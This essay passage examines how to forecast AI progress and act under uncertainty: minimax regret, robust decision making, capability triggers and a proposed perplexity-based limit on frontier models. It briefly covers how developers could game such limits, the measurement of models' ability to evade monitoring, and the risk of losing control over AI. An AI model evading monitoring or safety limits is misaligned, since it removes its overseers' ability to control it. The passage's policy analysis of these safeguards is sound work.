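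A confident prediction is not enough to make people want something. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 because its leaders expected people to work and socialise in virtual worlds. It spent tens of billions of dollars on the idea, but most people stayed away. A forecaster's financial interest is a reason to check a forecast carefully, but it doesn't prove the forecast false. A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts either more or less likely. In a survey published in 2020, about half of British medical students said AI made them less likely to choose radiology. If many had acted on that, the shortage of radiologists might have pushed hospitals to automate sooner, or raised pay and drawn the next class of students back.

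### Vinge's wall

Faster discovery could also make forecasting harder. Popper argued that nobody can anticipate future knowledge, and if AI speeds up research, more new knowledge will arrive each year. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made a version of this claim in a 1993 paper for NASA. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought progress would then become so fast that existing ways of understanding the world would stop working. Science fiction writers, he wrote, already felt "an opaque wall across the future", and the unknowable future they had once placed millions of years away now seemed close.

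Suppose technology forecasts become worthless after 20 years of discoveries at today's pace. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same amount of discovery would take two years. If the pace instead doubled every two years, it would take about six years, and the period that could be forecast would get shorter each year.

Research may not speed up that much, because discoveries tend to get harder to make. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the world has to double its research effort that often to maintain the pace. If productivity falls because people have already made the easier discoveries, at ten times the pace it would halve about every 1.3 years. AI companies might be able to double the number of AI researchers that quickly for a while, but they would need chips and electricity to run them.

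The historical record is a weak test of Vinge's claim. If growing research effort made it harder to forecast far ahead, forecasts should have become less accurate during the twentieth century. Wise found that fewer than half of the predictions from 1890 to 1940 had succeeded, and Albright's result for 1967 to 2000 was similar, so there is no obvious decline. But the two used different rules, and if falling research productivity cancelled out the extra effort, discovery may not have sped up much. A more recent case fits Vinge's claim better, because the AI Futures Project's model did not predict a speed-up in AI progress only three months ahead. But that is only one model, and forecasters had done well in 2025 at predicting AI test results a year ahead.

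Vinge's wall is also closer for some questions than for others. Faster research changes what laboratories discover sooner than it changes what pharmacies sell. Suppose that discovering a drug takes five years and testing and approving it takes seven. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to seven and a half, so drugs arrive only 1.6 times as fast. The slow step also helps forecasters, because every new drug that will go on sale within seven years is already in trials, and anyone can look it up.

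That window lasts only as long as the trials do. In 2020 regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, because governments paid for factories in advance and companies ran the stages of testing in parallel. Whether governments would do the same for thousands of AI-designed drugs is a political question, which we can't answer by forecasting how good AI will be at chemistry.

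## What use is a forecast whose probabilities cannot be trusted?

Suppose a country can replace the ageing software in its hospitals for $10 billion. If AI makes large cyberattacks easy by 2040, an attack on the old software would cost $100 billion, while the new software would prevent the whole loss. Nobody knows the probability p of such an attack, but the government may not need to. In billions, doing nothing has an expected cost of 100p and replacing the software costs 10 for certain, so replacing it pays whenever

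100p > 10, or p > 10%

A forecast that the chance is between 15% and 60% is enough to justify replacing the software, because the whole range is above the 10% at which replacement becomes worthwhile. A range of 1% to 60% leaves the choice open. A range of 8% to 12% also leaves it open, despite being much more precise, but the wrong choice would then cost little. Replacing the software when the chance is 8% wastes an average of $2 billion, as does doing nothing when the chance is 12%.

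The break-even probability also depends on how well the preparation works. If the new software would prevent only half the damage, the threshold rises to 20%, and the government can no longer decide from a forecast of "between 15% and 60%". Testing the software might then help the government more than consulting another forecaster. In a comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a risk researcher recommends working out such thresholds first, because people care about "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, only as it relates to specific decisions.

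More research can be worth paying for when the range is wide. Suppose the government thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 60%. The average is about 30%, so it would spend $10 billion to replace the software. If it could learn the true figure first, it would spend the $10 billion only if the chance was 60%. At 1% it would do nothing, for an expected cost of $1 billion. The average cost would then be $5.5 billion, so learning the true figure is worth up to $4.5 billion, provided the answer arrives before the attack.

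### Choosing without probabilities

That calculation required even odds on the two ends of the range, and some governments will have no basis for assigning them. Researchers call it deep uncertainty when people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

Scenario planning is the oldest common response. Planners write a few plausible scenarios and ask how each option would fare in them. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and other planners at Shell described futures in which oil-exporting countries restricted supply and the price jumped. Arab producers cut supply in October 1973, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Shell's managers reportedly adjusted faster than their competitors, though much of the evidence comes from Shell's own planners.

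Scenarios don't by themselves tell anyone what to choose. One rule that does is minimax regret, which the statistician L. J. Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in the same future. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With the hospital figures, in billions:

| Choice | Cost if attacked | Cost if not | Regret if attacked | Regret if not | Largest regret |
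|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the software | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The government should therefore replace the software. If it can replace only part of it, and cost and protection are proportional to the share replaced, then under the rule it should replace 90%, which limits the regret to 9 in either future.

With two options like these, the rule always gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance of attack, so it only appears to avoid probabilities. It would also recommend spending $10 billion to avoid $100 billion of damage from an alien landing, however unlikely the landing is.

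The rule's answer can also change when somebody adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose an official proposes connecting every hospital device to the internet without any protection, which would save $85 billion if no attack came and cost $300 billion if one did. Measured against that saving, the regret from replacing the software rises to $95 billion if there is no attack. The largest regret from doing nothing is still $90 billion, so the rule now selects doing nothing.

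RAND's researchers developed a more practical method, robust decision making, which looks for a policy that does tolerably well across many futures rather than best in one. It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a plan and say what would count as failure.
2. Use a computer model to run the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, varying things like prices, demand and the weather.
3. Find out what the futures in which it fails have in common.
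4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and repeat.

A water agency east of Los Angeles tested its long-term plan this way in the 2000s. The plan did worst when the climate became drier, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the ground, all at once. Using water more efficiently and capturing more storm water made the plan less vulnerable. The agency could learn this without agreeing on the probability of a drier climate. But the percentage of simulated futures in which a plan succeeds depends on which futures the analysts chose to simulate, so a plan that succeeds in 80% of them doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of success.

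All three methods need somebody to list the futures, so unknown unknowns remain a problem. A computer can simulate a million futures, but it varies only the quantities that somebody put in the model. A list can even omit a known danger. Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government had planned mainly for influenza, although another coronavirus had caused the SARS outbreak in 2003.

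### Acting on signs instead of dates

A town that can't forecast the year of its next flood can still decide to evacuate when the river reaches a certain mark. Similarly, some AI developers specify in advance which model abilities would require action, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One possible test has novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without, to measure how much the model improves their chances of success.

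Open Philanthropy notes that such commitments are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Someone who expects dangerous models in 2027 and someone who expects them in 2060 can sign the same commitment. But these commitments depend on accurate tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some limit, which is difficult once models pass the available tests. Errors in a test can also make a trigger useless. A trigger set at a score of 95% on the MMLU exams, for example, would never go off. Understanding AI reports that honest scores on these exams can't rise much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

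A list of dangerous abilities also leaves out those nobody has thought of. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a more general measure. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and its log-perplexity is

−(1/N) × Σ ln q

where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next and N is the number of tokens. Lower is better. A model that always hesitated between two equally likely tokens would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

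The perplexity scores of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit based on perplexity could therefore apply to a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had listed. The same ignorance makes it hard to decide where to set the limit. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

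A policy that sets no date may still need a forecast of how fast models will improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Suppose a company needs a new safeguard ready by the time its models reach a log-perplexity of 0.70, and the safeguard takes a year to build. At the old pace, the company could start work when its models reached 0.722. At the new pace, it would have to start at 0.856, and if it waited until 0.722, it would have about seven weeks.

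This problem disappears if developers stop at the limit until the safeguard is ready. Pachocki wants them to do that, and on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could change as safeguards improve and people become more capable. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. However, a developer that stops alone loses ground to its competitors. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, and cites this competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

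### Can developers game the measure?

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed the proposal but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards models for doing things like solving problems, can make them much more capable without changing the score. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

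| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Developers could also manipulate the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's point that changes in training could worsen the perplexity score without making the model any weaker, so developers could evade the limit with almost no sacrifice. A limit would give companies a reason to seek worse scores, when they usually want good ones. Kaplan also expects a limit on the first stage to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended.

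Kaplan's table shows that a limit on perplexity alone wouldn't work, but OpenAI had proposed other measurements too, and Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside the first stage. The objection that developers could game the measure is more damaging, because Pachocki's list of weaknesses doesn't include it. Kaplan would also track models' abilities after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures would be harder for a developer to fake than one, especially with outside auditors on the premises, which Kaplan also supports.

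Agreement on actual numbers is still some way off. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider different companies' scores directly comparable.

Regulators have already had trouble with a simpler trigger, the amount of computation used in training. Anthropic once supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation in California. But better algorithms let developers build stronger models with less computation, so that threshold can miss some very capable ones, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. People who choose a trigger don't have to forecast a date, but they are still forecasting that the measure they chose will keep rising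 along with the danger.

### The dispute over probabilities of catastrophe

Triggers are also attractive because the available probabilities of an AI catastrophe are so poor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use them at all. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a good personal record. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable cases or theory for human extinction by AI, and think a good record of forecasting elections is not evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

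Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even after months of debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. Their objection is partly about democracy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a hunch expressed as a percentage is not such a reason.

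Their argument about track records goes too far. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reveal reliably which is better. But they assume that the two forecast different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. A simpler check is to collect 300 unrelated events to which a forecaster gave 1%. If 1% was right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true chance was one in a million each time, almost certainly none will. So if none happened, that would be good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. It would still be hard to find comparable cases, since somebody who exaggerates the risk of earthquakes may not exaggerate the risk from AI.

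Governments sometimes act on personal probabilities for unique events. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, intelligence officials gave President Obama estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound, ranging from about 40% to 95%. Obama considered the odds roughly even and ordered the raid. But the officials had photographs and other evidence about the compound, and nobody has equally direct evidence about AI in 2100. They also learned within hours whether they were right.

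The tournament's median estimates were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. This disagreement over AI matters to an official only if the break-even risk for a precaution lies between the two figures. If the precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, both figures support it, and if it is worth taking only above 10%, neither does. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about bias, both figures could be far too high, and even the precaution with the 0.1% threshold might not be justified.

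Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument against calculations in which extinction is so bad that any chance of it justifies any precaution. They compare these to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. Such a calculation leads to the same policy whether the forecast is 3% or 0.0003%. It also leaves out whether the policy would reduce the risk. The hospital example included the assumption that the software would prevent the loss, but a national ban on some kind of AI might only move the work to a less careful country. One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that p(doom) doesn't even have a clear baseline, because companies make AI more controllable as a normal part of building a product.

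Another reader's reply, that uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions, is harder to answer. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk of catastrophe. That is also a forecast, with no better reference class than the forecasts they reject. They want policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

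Narayanan and Kapoor's standard would also rule out most insurance. People buy fire insurance although most of them will never have a fire. Replacing the hospital software costs $10 billion and returns nothing if the chance of attack is negligible, so it fails their standard unless it saves $10 billion in some other way. They have good reason to demand more than a survey median before a government restricts what people may do, but their standard is too strict for a precaution that costs little and restricts nobody.

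### Preparing for more than one future

The best part of their case is the proposal they developed in their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology. They want governments to make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb shocks and recover, so that less depends on predicting which shock will come.

A variation on the hospital example shows why this can pay. Suppose that for the same $10 billion, hospitals could learn to work for two weeks without their computers, using paper records and spare equipment. That would help after an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary one, a long power cut, a solar storm or a faulty update. If each of the five independently has a 3% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, none reaches the 10% threshold alone, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, so the preparation pays. It would also help against computer failures that nobody has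 listed, without the government having to guess their probability.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals had to cancel appointments and operations. A plan that relied only on better security software would have been little help, because the security software itself had failed. Staff who could work on paper were useful regardless of what had caused the crash.

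Resilience works when people survive a shock and can repair the damage, so it offers little against some dangers that worry AI researchers, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Anyone who thinks those dangers are likely has reason to want limits on AI development as well. Spare equipment and paper records also cost money every year, and officials who can't name the disaster they are preparing for may find it hard to defend that spending when nothing happens.
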